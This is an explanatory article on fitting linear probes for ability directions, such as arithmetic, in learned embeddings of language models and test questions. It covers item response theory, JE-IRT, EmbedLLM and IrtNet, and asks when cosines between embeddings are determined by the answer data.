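# Linear probes for ability directions in embeddings of language models and questions

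## What an ability direction is

An ability direction is a direction, in a space of vectors, that researchers match to an ability such as arithmetic. The vectors represent language models and test questions, and are learned from a record of which model answered which question correctly. When the match is good, a question's vector points along the direction if the question requires the ability and elsewhere if it doesn't.

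Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, fitted a direction to mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects, and found that it also picks out quantitative questions in virology and global facts. They take this as a sign that the embedding space holds abilities that cut across subjects. This would be useful to know because subject labels come from school curricula, and the strengths of language models may not follow the same divisions. But a direction can pick out these questions for several reasons, and only some of them involve a skill.

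### The response matrix

The starting data is a table called the response matrix, with a row for each language model and a column for each question. A cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, treats this table as the end product of every AI evaluation, though in some evaluations the cells hold partial credit or stay empty. Real response matrices have far more questions than models. The textbook's matrix for the benchmark MMLU-Pro covers 48 models and 12,257 questions. Yao and colleagues used data on 112 models and 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks, which Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had collected for *EmbedLLM*, an earlier method of turning language models into vectors.

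A small invented example shows what such a table can reveal:

| | School arithmetic | Virology: work out a prevalence | Virology: name a virus family | History: date a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two virology questions share a subject but differ in which models answered them correctly. Models A and C got the prevalence question right and model B got it wrong, as on the school arithmetic question. An ability direction is meant to capture patterns like this one. However, a match across only three models is weak evidence that two questions are related, because a column with three right-or-wrong entries can take only eight forms, so unrelated questions will often match by chance.

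### Item response theory

Models A and B each score two out of four, although their results differ on every question. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that analyze answers to individual questions, not just the total score. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes them as latent factor models, meaning that they explain answers by quantities nobody observes directly. Psychologists built them for people taking tests, but here the test-taker is a language model.

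The one-parameter formula, also called the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the ability of the language model and b is the difficulty of the question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, points out that under this formula the number of correct answers carries all the information about ability, and it makes no difference which questions they were. Anyone who reports only an average benchmark score is therefore assuming something like the Rasch model, usually without checking it.

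The two-parameter formula adds the discrimination of the question, a, which sets how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

For a language model with θ = 1 and a question with b = 0.5 and a = 2, a(θ − b) = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the chance of a correct answer is σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 73%. A weaker model with θ = 0 has a 27% chance. If the question had a = 0.5 instead, the chances would be 56% and 44%, and the question would barely distinguish the two models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted these formulas to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Discrimination (a) varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

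Both formulas still give each language model a single number. As long as a is positive, the model with the higher θ has the better chance on every question, and no choice of values will favour A over B on arithmetic and B over A on history. The multidimensional formula removes that restriction:

P(correct) = σ(a · θ − b)

Now θ is a list of numbers, one for each ability, and a is a list of the same length that gives the weight of each ability in the question. The dot product a · θ multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Difficulty b is still a single number, but it is now subtracted from the product, so its scale differs from that of b in the two-parameter model. If model A has abilities (2, 0) and model B has abilities (0, 2), then on a question with a = (1, 0) and b = 1, A has a 73% chance of answering correctly and B has a 27% chance. On a question with a = (0, 1) and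 the same difficulty, the two chances are swapped.

This formula is compensatory, which means that plenty of one ability can make up for a lack of another. That assumption is doubtful for a question on disease prevalence, where skill at division may not help a model that has the wrong definition of prevalence. Fitting the formula also doesn't label any coordinate as "arithmetic" or another ability, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product and predicted probability unchanged. An ability therefore need not lie along any coordinate, so researchers use a probe to find its direction.

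### Embeddings and linear probes

An embedding here is a vector that represents a language model or a question. A model's embedding serves as θ, and training fits it to the model's row of the response matrix. A question's embedding serves as a and b. Ordinary multidimensional IRT fits it to the question's column, so a new question has no embedding until some models have answered it. JE-IRT instead computes it from the question's text, using a small network trained to predict which models will answer correctly.

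The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, regardless of their lengths. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposites. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and its dot product with (1, 0) is 3, so the cosine is 0.6. Doubling the vector to (6, 8) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.6. The alignment score of a question is the cosine between its embedding and the probe direction, so the embedding's length does not affect the score.

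A linear probe is a direction or a linear classifier fitted to vectors to read off one property. A typical probe computes w · x + c, a weighted sum of the entries of a vector x plus a constant, and labels the vector "arithmetic" if the result is positive. Researchers fit the weights w to labelled examples. The arithmetic direction in JE-IRT is even simpler to compute, as the average of one group of embeddings minus the average of another. Researchers keep probes simple deliberately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a complicated probe may compute the property itself from incidental features, in which case its success would be weak evidence about the vectors.

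A probe can also predict a number. Zhuang and colleagues left one benchmark out, learned model embeddings from the other nine, and fitted a linear formula from the embeddings to each model's accuracy on the missing benchmark. They repeated this for 100 random splits of the models and tested each time whether the predicted ranking of the held-out models agreed with the real one. The agreement was statistically significant in all 100 splits for the mathematics benchmark MathQA, but in only 6 for ASDiv, a set of mathematical word problems.

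The probe's failure on ASDiv is weak evidence that the embeddings lack information about arithmetic. Yao and colleagues put the average accuracy on ASDiv at about 4%, which leaves hardly any difference between models for a probe to predict. The probe's success on MathQA might have nothing to do with mathematics specifically. Models that do well on one kind of question tend to do well on all of them, a pattern known as a general factor, so overall strength alone could put the models in roughly the right order.

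### Learned embeddings and hidden activations

Most research on probes concerns a different kind of vector, the hidden activations that a language model computes while it processes text. Alain and Bengio proposed the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study a neural network layer by layer. They found that classes were easier to separate with a linear probe in deeper layers.

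A successful linear probe on hidden activations shows that a linear formula can recover a property from them, but not that the model uses that property. A failed probe doesn't show that the property is absent, since it may be encoded non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

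Researchers who work with activations can go further and test whether a direction has a causal effect, by changing the activations during the computation. Barez and colleagues describe two such tests. The first deletes the part of an activation vector h that lies along the probe direction w, replacing h with h − (h · w/‖w‖²)w, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the model then gets worse at the task, the deleted information probably mattered to it. The second adds a multiple of w to h and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts. Neither test is conclusive, because a model may hold the same information in a second place, so that the deletion changes nothing, and an added vector may disturb several features at once.

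The JE-IRT vectors are learned from language models' answers and contain nothing from inside the models. Deleting the arithmetic component of a model's embedding therefore changes the forecast of that model's answers, but not the answers themselves. Yao and colleagues took their averaging method from work on hidden activations, where Barez and colleagues count it among the standard methods, but the interventions that researchers use to check it there can't be used to check it on learned embeddings.

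The learned embeddings have some advantages over activations. They put 112 language models in one space, whereas a probe on activations normally applies to one model at a time. They require only the models' answers, so they also work for models whose developers keep the internals private. Question embeddings are also trained only to predict which models answer correctly, while a language model's activations may hold plenty of information that never helps it answer anything.

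### Three readings of "the probe found arithmetic"

A probe fitted to mathematics questions might give a high alignment score to a virology question about prevalence. This could mean that the direction sorts questions by their wording, sorts them by which models answer them correctly, or tracks one capability that models use in many subjects. Evidence for a weaker one of these claims doesn't establish a stronger one.

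Under the wording interpretation, the direction responds to digits, units and phrases such as "per year", which mathematics questions and prevalence questions share. This interpretation requires only that the probe separate questions that look mathematical from questions that don't. To test whether the direction reflects more than wording, one can fit the same probe to vectors from the text encoder, the fixed network that turns a question's wording into numbers before any model's answers are used. If the ranking barely changes, the answers have added little. Wording will always have some influence, because JE-IRT computes every question embedding from text.

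The success reading is a claim about the response matrix, so the evidence for it has to come from there. To test it, one would split virology questions that were not used to fit the probe into those with high and those with low alignment scores. Language models that are good at mathematics should then do better on the high-scoring questions by a wider margin than their overall strength predicts. A clear result would establish a shared pattern of success but not its cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a probe meant for a property z may instead respond to a correlated property z*, which here could be difficulty or a preference for numerical answer options. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a related warning about a coding benchmark whose questions had leaked into training data, where the scores can form a perfectly orderly scale that measures memorisation.

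Under the capability reading, there is a cross-subject skill that affects success on questions from several subjects and can vary separately from a model's overall strength. Establishing this requires changing the questions or the models, not just observing more answers of the same kind. One could remove the calculation from the prevalence question but keep its topic, and see whether the pattern of success changes. One could also train a language model on arithmetic alone and check whether it improves on virology calculations but not on virology facts.

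Studies of hidden activations show why this reading can't be taken for granted, even when two questions contain the same sum. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written once in numerals and again in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals and 36.4% in English words. The study then located each model's arithmetic circuit, the 1% of internal units that contributed most to its answers, separately for each format. Of the units that belonged to either the numeral circuit or the English one, about 14.5% belonged to both. Chance would give about 0.5%, but a single shared mechanism would give far more overlap than the study found. Models with more overlap did better in English (r = 0.75).

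*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds more sharing across formats. It reports a small core of neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, while less important neurons are increasingly specific to one format. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), five models used largely separate circuits for arithmetic and language tasks. This makes it at least plausible that arithmetic ability can vary independently of language ability, though the study used only one method of finding circuits.

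The capability reading does not require all 112 models to calculate in the same way. De Varda and colleagues note that many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A skill in the behavioural sense can be real and useful for prediction even if each model implements it differently, and experiments that change the questions or the training could support the capability reading without examining the models' internals. No direction in the learned space can establish the further claim that a single mechanism does the arithmetic in both virology and school mathematics, because that claim is about hidden activations.

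## Learning the embeddings from right and wrong answers

Training adjusts the model and question embeddings so that together they predict which answers in the response matrix are right. The prediction formula matters when fitting a probe because it determines which features of the vectors reflect the answers and which are arbitrary results of training.

### The EmbedLLM data

Zhuang and colleagues tested 112 open models on the test questions of ten benchmarks. The models ranged from general chat models such as Llama 2 to models specialised in code, medicine, physics or mathematics. A standard software package marked each answer right or wrong, which gave a response matrix of about four million cells. They randomly assigned 80% of the questions to training, 10% to choosing settings and 10% to the final test. Every model appears in all three parts, so the test measures how well the vectors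 predict whether a model seen in training will correctly answer new questions from the same benchmarks.

The share of right answers varies greatly between benchmarks. The averages below come from *Learning Compact Representations of LLM Abilities via Item Response Theory* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces IrtNet, another method trained on the same data.

| Benchmark | Content | Average accuracy |
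|---|---|---|
| PIQA | everyday physical common sense | 78% |
| MMLU | 57 school and professional subjects | 53% |
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics word problems | 42% |
| MedMCQA | medical exam questions | 42% |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 36% |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 34% |
| MathQA | mathematics word problems with answer options | 33% |
| LogiQA | logical reasoning | 29% |
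| GPQA | graduate-level science | 21% |
| ASDiv | mathematics word problems | 4% |

Some of these cells hold little information about ability. SocialIQA offers three options per question, so 34% is about what guessing would give. ASDiv's word problems are no harder than those in GSM8K, yet the average is 4% instead of 42%, so most of its zeros probably reflect how the software extracted or marked the answers. When Chen, Wang and colleagues used IrtNet to choose one model for each question, the chosen models got 66.7% of the ASDiv questions right, so at least a few models did far better than the average. A method trained on these data could therefore learn which models give answers in the form that the ASDiv marking accepts, and this could be mistaken for an arithmetic ability.

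The response matrix can't distinguish a failed calculation from a correct answer in the wrong form, because it doesn't include the answers themselves. *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (2026) adds each model's answer text to the input and finds that the resulting embeddings predict facts about behaviour, style and provenance that embeddings based on correctness miss.

### EmbedLLM as a factorisation

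EmbedLLM computes a prediction in four steps:

1. A fixed text encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns the question into 768 numbers.
2. A trained projection layer maps these to a shorter vector q.
3. The method looks up the language model's vector m in a table and multiplies it with q entry by entry.
4. A linear classifier turns the products into one score for "right" and one for "wrong", and the function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

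Because the classifier is linear, the whole calculation reduces to

P(correct) = σ(w₁m₁q₁ + w₂m₂q₂ + … + c)

where the weights w and the constant c are the same for every model and question. Absorbing each weight into the matching entry of the model's vector leaves σ(m · q + c). Zhuang and colleagues call this matrix factorisation, since it approximates a large table by the product of two much thinner ones, one of model vectors and one of question vectors.

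The formula has no separate term for a question's difficulty, so the question vector has to encode it. If nearly every model fails a question, that question's vector must have a low dot product with nearly every model vector. The vector's direction therefore depends on the question's difficulty as well as its topic, which makes it harder to interpret directions as abilities.

### JE-IRT step by step

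JE-IRT keeps the table of model vectors but changes the question side and the formula. Yao and colleagues start from a fixed text encoder, either all-mpnet-base-v2 or the newer ModernBERT-Large. The adapter, a network of two layers with a hidden layer twice as wide as the encoder's output, maps the encoder's vector to the question embedding q. The prediction is then

P(correct) = σ(m · q/‖q‖ − ‖q‖)

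where ‖q‖ is the length of q. Dividing q by its length leaves a vector of length one that holds only the direction. The dot product with m is then the projection of the model embedding on that direction, in other words how far the model embedding reaches along it. Yao and colleagues treat this projection as the model's ability on the question and the length ‖q‖ as the question's difficulty.

Suppose a question has the embedding q = (1.2, 0.9). Its length is √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5 and its direction is (0.8, 0.6). A model with the embedding (3, 0) has a projection of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 onto this direction, so its chance of a correct answer is σ(2.4 − 1.5) = σ(0.9) = 71%. A model at (0, 3) has a projection of 1.8 and a chance of σ(0.3) = 57%. Doubling the question embedding to (2.4, 1.8) raises its length to 3 without changing either projection, so the chances fall to 35% and 23%. On a question with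 the direction (0.6, 0.8), the model at (0, 3) would have the better chance, so the ranking of the models can differ between questions.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the cells in the training set:

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model at (3, 0) answers the first question correctly, the loss is −ln 0.71 = 0.34, and if it answers wrongly, the loss is −ln 0.29 = 1.24. Each training step then moves the model embedding along the question's direction by an amount proportional to y − P. A correct answer here moves it forward by 0.29 times the step size and a wrong answer moves it back by 0.71 times the step size, so surprising answers have more effect.

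Each question's embedding is updated in the same steps. Its direction turns towards the embeddings of models that did better than predicted, and its length grows if the models did worse overall than predicted. These changes go through the adapter, whose weights all questions share, so an update for one prevalence question also moves other questions that the text encoder places nearby, whether or not the same models answer them correctly. Wording can therefore affect an alignment score.

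Yao and colleagues prove that questions whose embeddings have a high cosine must have similar predictions. If two question embeddings have the same length and a cosine of 1 − ε, any model m's predicted chances of answering the two questions correctly differ by at most ¼ × √(2ε) × ‖m‖. For a cosine of 0.98 and a model embedding of length 3, the limit is 15 percentage points. The converse does not hold, so questions with similar predictions need not have a high cosine.

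### JE-IRT as multidimensional item response theory

The JE-IRT formula is the special case of the multidimensional formula σ(a · θ − b) in which θ = m, a = q/‖q‖ and b = ‖q‖. The discrimination vector a therefore always has length one.

Yao and colleagues deliberately fixed the length of a. If it could vary, it would scale the effect of ability differently for each question, so the same difference in angle would matter more on some questions than on others. Training could also lengthen a and change b to compensate, with little effect on the predictions.

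One side effect of the restriction is that b can't be negative, because it is a length. In ordinary multidimensional IRT an easy question can have a negative b, but in JE-IRT a model has a better than even chance of answering a question correctly only if its projection is positive.

The other side effect arises with questions that separate strong from weak models poorly, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or most models guess. Ordinary IRT gives such a question a short discrimination vector, whereas JE-IRT has to turn the question's embedding towards a direction in which the models barely differ. The embedding's direction therefore depends on both which ability the question measures and how well it measures it, so an arithmetic question could get a low alignment score just because it is badly written.

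### How well the predictions match the answers

Yao and colleagues compared JE-IRT with five other ways of predicting the cells for the test questions:

| Method | What the prediction depends on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall majority | nothing: the same prediction for every cell | 63.4% |
| Majority per model | which model is answering | 63.6% |
| Majority per benchmark | which benchmark the question is from | 71.1% |
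| Nearest neighbours | answers to questions with similar text vectors | 71.5% |
| EmbedLLM, 252 dimensions | the factorisation described above | 74.1% |

JE-IRT exceeded EmbedLLM's accuracy with 16 dimensions using ModernBERT and about 64 using all-mpnet-base-v2. Accuracy peaked at around 256 dimensions for both encoders. For a random sample of ten models, accuracy averaged 74.7% with ModernBERT and 73.9% with all-mpnet-base-v2.

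Knowing the benchmark accounts for 7.7 of the 10.7 points that separate EmbedLLM from the crudest guess, the overall majority. Yao and colleagues conclude from the comparison that JE-IRT captures a real interaction between models and questions, beyond model strength or question difficulty alone. The table only partly supports this, because it omits an obvious baseline that combines a single strength for each model with a single difficulty for each question, predicted from the question's text.

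Their routing experiment is better evidence. For each test question they selected the model with the highest predicted chance of success and checked whether it had answered correctly. Difficulty lowers every model's chance without changing their order, so using a forecast based on strength and difficulty alone would mean selecting the same model every time. Always selecting the model with the best average gave a correct answer on 55.6% of questions. JE-IRT reached 65.2% with ModernBERT and 64.3% with all-mpnet-base-v2, so its vectors must contain information about which models suit which questions. Much of that information is about whole benchmarks, since selecting the best model for each benchmark already gave 62.0%. The remaining two or three points could reflect abilities that are narrower than a benchmark or that cut across several.

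When Yao and colleagues switched off all regularisation (the measures that discourage memorising) and trained directly on the test questions, 128-dimensional JE-IRT reached 92.6% accuracy with ModernBERT and 97.4% with all-mpnet-base-v2. The vectors have plenty of room to store individual answers, so only accuracy on new questions shows that they have captured anything general.

Small differences between papers also mean little. Chen, Wang and colleagues merged repeated answers to the same question, leaving 35,673 questions, and then measured 64.7% for nearest neighbours, 70.6% for EmbedLLM and 72.2% for IrtNet. The merging removed only about 1% of the questions, so it is unlikely to explain the whole seven-point drop for nearest neighbours. IrtNet's 72.2% therefore doesn't show that it predicts worse than JE-IRT.

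### Question length as difficulty

Yao and colleagues tested whether harder questions have longer embeddings by sorting the questions by embedding length into 20 groups of equal size. Average accuracy fell almost steadily from the shortest group to the longest. They also used embedding length alone to predict wrong answers, and the area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.73 and 0.77 for the two encoders. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer belongs to a question with a longer embedding than a randomly chosen right answer does, so random guessing would give 0.5. No score that depends only on the question could reach an AUC of 1, because most questions have right answers from some models and wrong answers from others.

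A question's difficulty for the average model depends on the length of the question's embedding minus the projection of the average model embedding on the question's direction, so length alone doesn't determine difficulty. If that projection is larger for one direction than another, a question with a long embedding in the first direction can be easier than one with a short embedding in the second.

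### Adding a new model

EmbedLLM needs retraining to add a new language model. JE-IRT can instead keep all question embeddings fixed and fit one vector for the new model by ordinary logistic regression, with one coefficient per embedding dimension.

Yao and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of ten models in turn and adding it back afterwards. With 1% of the training questions, or roughly 290, accuracy averaged 71.0% with ModernBERT and 72.3% with all-mpnet-base-v2. With 5%, it averaged 73.9% and 73.6%, within one percentage point of the accuracy from joint training with all 112 models.

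The results differed by encoder when six more recent models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, were added. With 1% of the data, all-mpnet-base-v2 gave 73.5% and ModernBERT gave 63.2%. With all the data, they gave 75.4% and 72.4%.

The shortcut is limited because the question embeddings encode only distinctions that mattered for the original 112 models. If a newer model is good at a kind of question that all the older ones failed equally, the training answers had no differences from which to learn a direction for that ability, and adding a vector for the new model can't create one.

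### Which cosines the answers determine

An alignment score is a cosine, so it only means something if the answers determine the angles between vectors. In EmbedLLM they don't. Multiply every question vector by an invertible matrix A, and every model vector by the transpose of its inverse, A⁻ᵀ. The two changes cancel:

(A⁻ᵀm) · (Aq) = mᵀA⁻¹Aq = m · q

Every prediction stays the same because the projection layer can absorb A. The published loss depends only on the predictions, so it also stays the same.

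The angles can change a lot. For example, the questions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and a model at (2, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with them. If we triple the first entry of every question vector and divide the first entry of every model vector by three, the questions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The model becomes (2/3, 1), and its dot products are still 3 and 1. Making the same change to the second entries instead would give a cosine of −0.8. A probe on these vectors could therefore suggest that the questions require the same ability, unrelated abilities or opposite ones, even though all three versions fit the answers equally well.

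In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus analysed this problem for recommender systems, where users and products take the place of models and questions. They proved that one common training objective does not fix the scale of each dimension. In an extreme case, one choice of scales gives every pair of different products a cosine of zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 products in five known clusters, and found that three reasonable choices of scale produced very different patterns of similarity from the same trained system. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends this to all invertible linear maps and recommends relying on quantities that such maps leave unchanged.

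Collecting more answers would not help. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) notes that even the true probability for every cell would not determine the vectors uniquely. This is a separate problem from having few models and many questions, whose effect on estimates Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*

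Extra constraints during training help. Steck and colleagues show that penalising the size of each set of vectors separately leaves only rotations and reflections free, which don't affect cosines. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses this kind of penalty on a response matrix of language models. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) instead argues for forcing the vectors to length one during training. Scaling them afterwards doesn't fix the problem, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

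JE-IRT follows Bouhsine's advice in effect, since its formula divides by the length of the question embedding at every training step. Its lengths also carry the difficulty, which ties them down further. Suppose that a matrix A acts on the question embeddings and a matrix B on the model embeddings, and that no prediction changes:

(Bm) · (Aq)/‖Aq‖ − ‖Aq‖ = m · q/‖q‖ − ‖q‖

If this holds for every possible m and q, it holds for m = 0, which gives ‖Aq‖ = ‖q‖. A linear map that preserves all lengths is a rotation, a reflection, or a combination of the two. The dot products must then match as well, which requires B = A. So the only linear change still possible is to rotate or reflect the whole space. A probe direction computed from the question embeddings rotates or reflects with them, and every alignment score stays the same.

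This proof does not cover two kinds of freedom in the embeddings. The first is a shift, which adds the same vector t to all model embeddings and so increases every projection by t · q/‖q‖. Lengthening each question embedding by the same amount cancels the change, as long as no length becomes negative. With t = (1, 0), the question from the earlier example grows from length 1.5 to 2.3, while a question of length 2 along (0, 1) keeps its length. This reverses the order of the two lengths without changing any prediction.

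The usual remedy is to require abilities to average zero, as Chen and colleagues describe in their review of item response theory. The published JE-IRT loss does not include this requirement. The shift does not change the cosines between question embeddings, but it does change any average of unscaled question embeddings, because longer embeddings have more weight in the average.

The second kind of freedom arises when there are more dimensions than models. The derivation considered every possible m, but the data contain only 112 models, whose embeddings span at most 112 of the 256 dimensions in the most accurate version of JE-IRT. The model embeddings have no component in the remaining 144 or more dimensions. For example, consider two models at (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and two questions of length one at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each model has the same chance of answering either question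 correctly, even though the cosine between the questions is −0.28.

The answers affect how much of a question embedding lies in the spare dimensions, because that part makes the question less discriminating. They don't constrain the direction of that part, which depends on the text encoder and chance in training. A cautious analyst would project the question embeddings onto the space spanned by the model embeddings before computing cosines, or check that the result also appears with 64 dimensions or fewer.

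Even when the data fully determine a cosine, it may not measure similarity of ability. Separate penalties produce a unique solution, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that solution gives the best semantic similarities in practice.

### IrtNet and IRT-Router

IrtNet also predicts answers with σ(a · θ − b), but it computes a and b from the question's text as separate outputs and doesn't limit the length of a. To compute them, it passes the text encoder's output through a mixture of experts, a set of 40 small networks whose results it blends in proportions that depend on the question. Replacing the mixture with a single network of the same size lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 71.3%. The separate b tracked difficulty well, as its average on each of the ten benchmarks had a correlation of −0.97 with average accuracy.

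IrtNet's discrimination vectors are harder to interpret. Chen, Wang and colleagues take a high entry in a question's discrimination vector a to mean that the question depends heavily on the corresponding ability. But a is unconstrained and the published loss has no penalty, so, as with EmbedLLM, another equally accurate solution could have quite different entries. A probe for arithmetic on these vectors would have the cosine problem that JE-IRT mostly avoids.

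In *IRT-Router*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead compute each language model's vector from a short written profile, which gives its developer, release date and main features. A text encoder and a trained layer convert the profile into 25 ability values. The researchers trained the system on answers from 20 models. It can make predictions for a new model without using any of that model's answers, but its predictions for the one new model they tried, Claude 3.5 Haiku, were weak, with an accuracy of 67% and an AUC of 0.62. Two models with nearly identical profiles get nearly identical ability values, even if they answer questions very differently.

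One version of IRT-Router names its 25 abilities in advance. Song and colleagues group similar questions, ask a language model which of these abilities a few samples from each group require, and build the result into the formula. Fixing which abilities each question depends on is a standard way to remove the freedom to rotate the embeddings, and it makes a probe unnecessary because each dimension already has a label. But the labels come from a language model's judgement of the question text, so a dimension named "arithmetic" would not be evidence that the pattern of right and wrong answers contains an arithmetic ability.

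## Fitting a probe to the embeddings

Once the question embeddings are trained, fitting an ability direction takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing which questions to compare and which to hold out for checking the result is harder.

### The procedure

A researcher who wants a difference-of-means direction goes through five steps:

1. Choose a labelled group A of questions that require the ability and a reference group B of questions that don't.
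2. Set aside some questions from both groups.
3. Average the embeddings of the remaining questions in each group, which gives the means μ_A and μ_B.
4. Subtract one mean from the other and scale the result to length one.
5. Score every question of interest, including those set aside, by its cosine with the direction.

The last two steps are

v = (μ_A − μ_B)/‖μ_A − μ_B‖

score(q) = q · v/‖q‖

where v is the direction and the score is the alignment score. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common. A property that is more frequent in group A stays in v, whether or not it has anything to do with the ability, so choosing the reference group means choosing what to cancel.

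For the arithmetic axis, Yao and colleagues used three mathematics subjects from MMLU as group A. Their main definition gives "all remaining questions" as an example of group B, but an appendix describes it as the remaining non-arithmetic questions. Under the first description, group B would include GSM8K, MathQA and ASDiv, which are also in the data, and the direction would partly capture how MMLU's mathematics questions differ from other mathematics questions.

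Yao and colleagues score every question and describe no held-out set for the probe. This alone is a small problem, because one question has little influence on a mean of hundreds. But training the adapter also adjusted the embeddings of its training questions to fit the answers to those questions. A strict test would therefore use questions that were not used to train the adapter or fit the probe.

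Testing a probe on randomly held-out questions may still overestimate how well it generalizes. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) fitted probes for language proficiency and found that performance dropped by 37.9% on unseen datasets. It attributes the drop to the probes learning the language and topic of the texts instead of the writers' proficiency. Holding out whole subjects or benchmarks guards against this better than holding out random questions.

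### Origins in the search for truth directions

Yao and colleagues took the method from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in the hidden activations of Llama 2 models. Their statements were short and unambiguous, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones and called the result a mass-mean probe.

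Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe to 80% of one dataset, then tested it on the other 20% and on different datasets. In the two larger models, probes fitted to comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Yao and colleagues fit the arithmetic axis in one subject and look for it in others, hoping it will generalize in a similar way.

The main argument for the averaging method came from an intervention in which Marks and Tegmark added the probe direction to a model's activations while it classified false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements true as confidently as true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction fitted to statements about cities scored 0.77, while a logistic regression direction fitted to the same statements scored 0.13. Averaged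 over this intervention and its reverse, difference of means scored highest in seven of eight combinations of model and training data, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate even when only one finds a direction that has much effect on the model's output.

The same experiment also shows that a correlate can pass a causal test. Marks and Tegmark fitted another direction to likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, and it still scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They suggest this is because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in the Spanish dataset (r = 0.95).

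Better training data can reduce this problem. Statements about cities that contain closely associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", tend to be true, while their negations tend to be false. When Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to both kinds of statement, the effect of the association tended to cancel out and the probes did better on new datasets. For an arithmetic direction, including dates and quantities in the reference group could help cancel the effect of digits.

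### Comparison with logistic regression

Logistic regression fits the formula

P(mathematics) = σ(w · x + c)

by choosing the weights w and constant c that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled questions. Its aim is to separate the groups, so w depends on how questions vary within each group as well as on the difference between the means. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B). This is also the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds, a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

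For example, suppose that the means differ by (1, 0) and that questions in both groups vary most along (1, 1), perhaps because some have longer texts than others. If Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2/3, −1/3), so logistic regression gives a direction 27 degrees away from the difference of means. The choice affects how questions rank:

| Question embedding | Cosine with difference of means | Cosine with logistic regression |
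|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| (1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Logistic regression gives the first question a lower score because variation along (1, 1) is common in both groups and so does little to identify a question's group. This adjustment helps sort questions into groups, but it moves the direction away from the average difference between the groups. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) finds the same problem in image recognition networks, where classifiers fitted to a concept also pick up unrelated signals that help with the separation. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate groups better when they differ most in something other than their means.

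Difference of means and a trained linear probe seem to detect concepts in text about equally well. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, found no statistically significant difference between them, and *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.946 for both on this benchmark. These results are for hidden activations, and they measure detection. The Llama 2 experiment showed that how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to whether it is the right direction.

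Within-group variation also matters when comparing two probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found in simulations that the cosine between a probe's direction and one suited to new data, adjusted for the covariance of those data, predicted how well the probe would work on them. An arithmetic direction and a physics direction could therefore have a low ordinary cosine and still rank a particular set of questions similarly.

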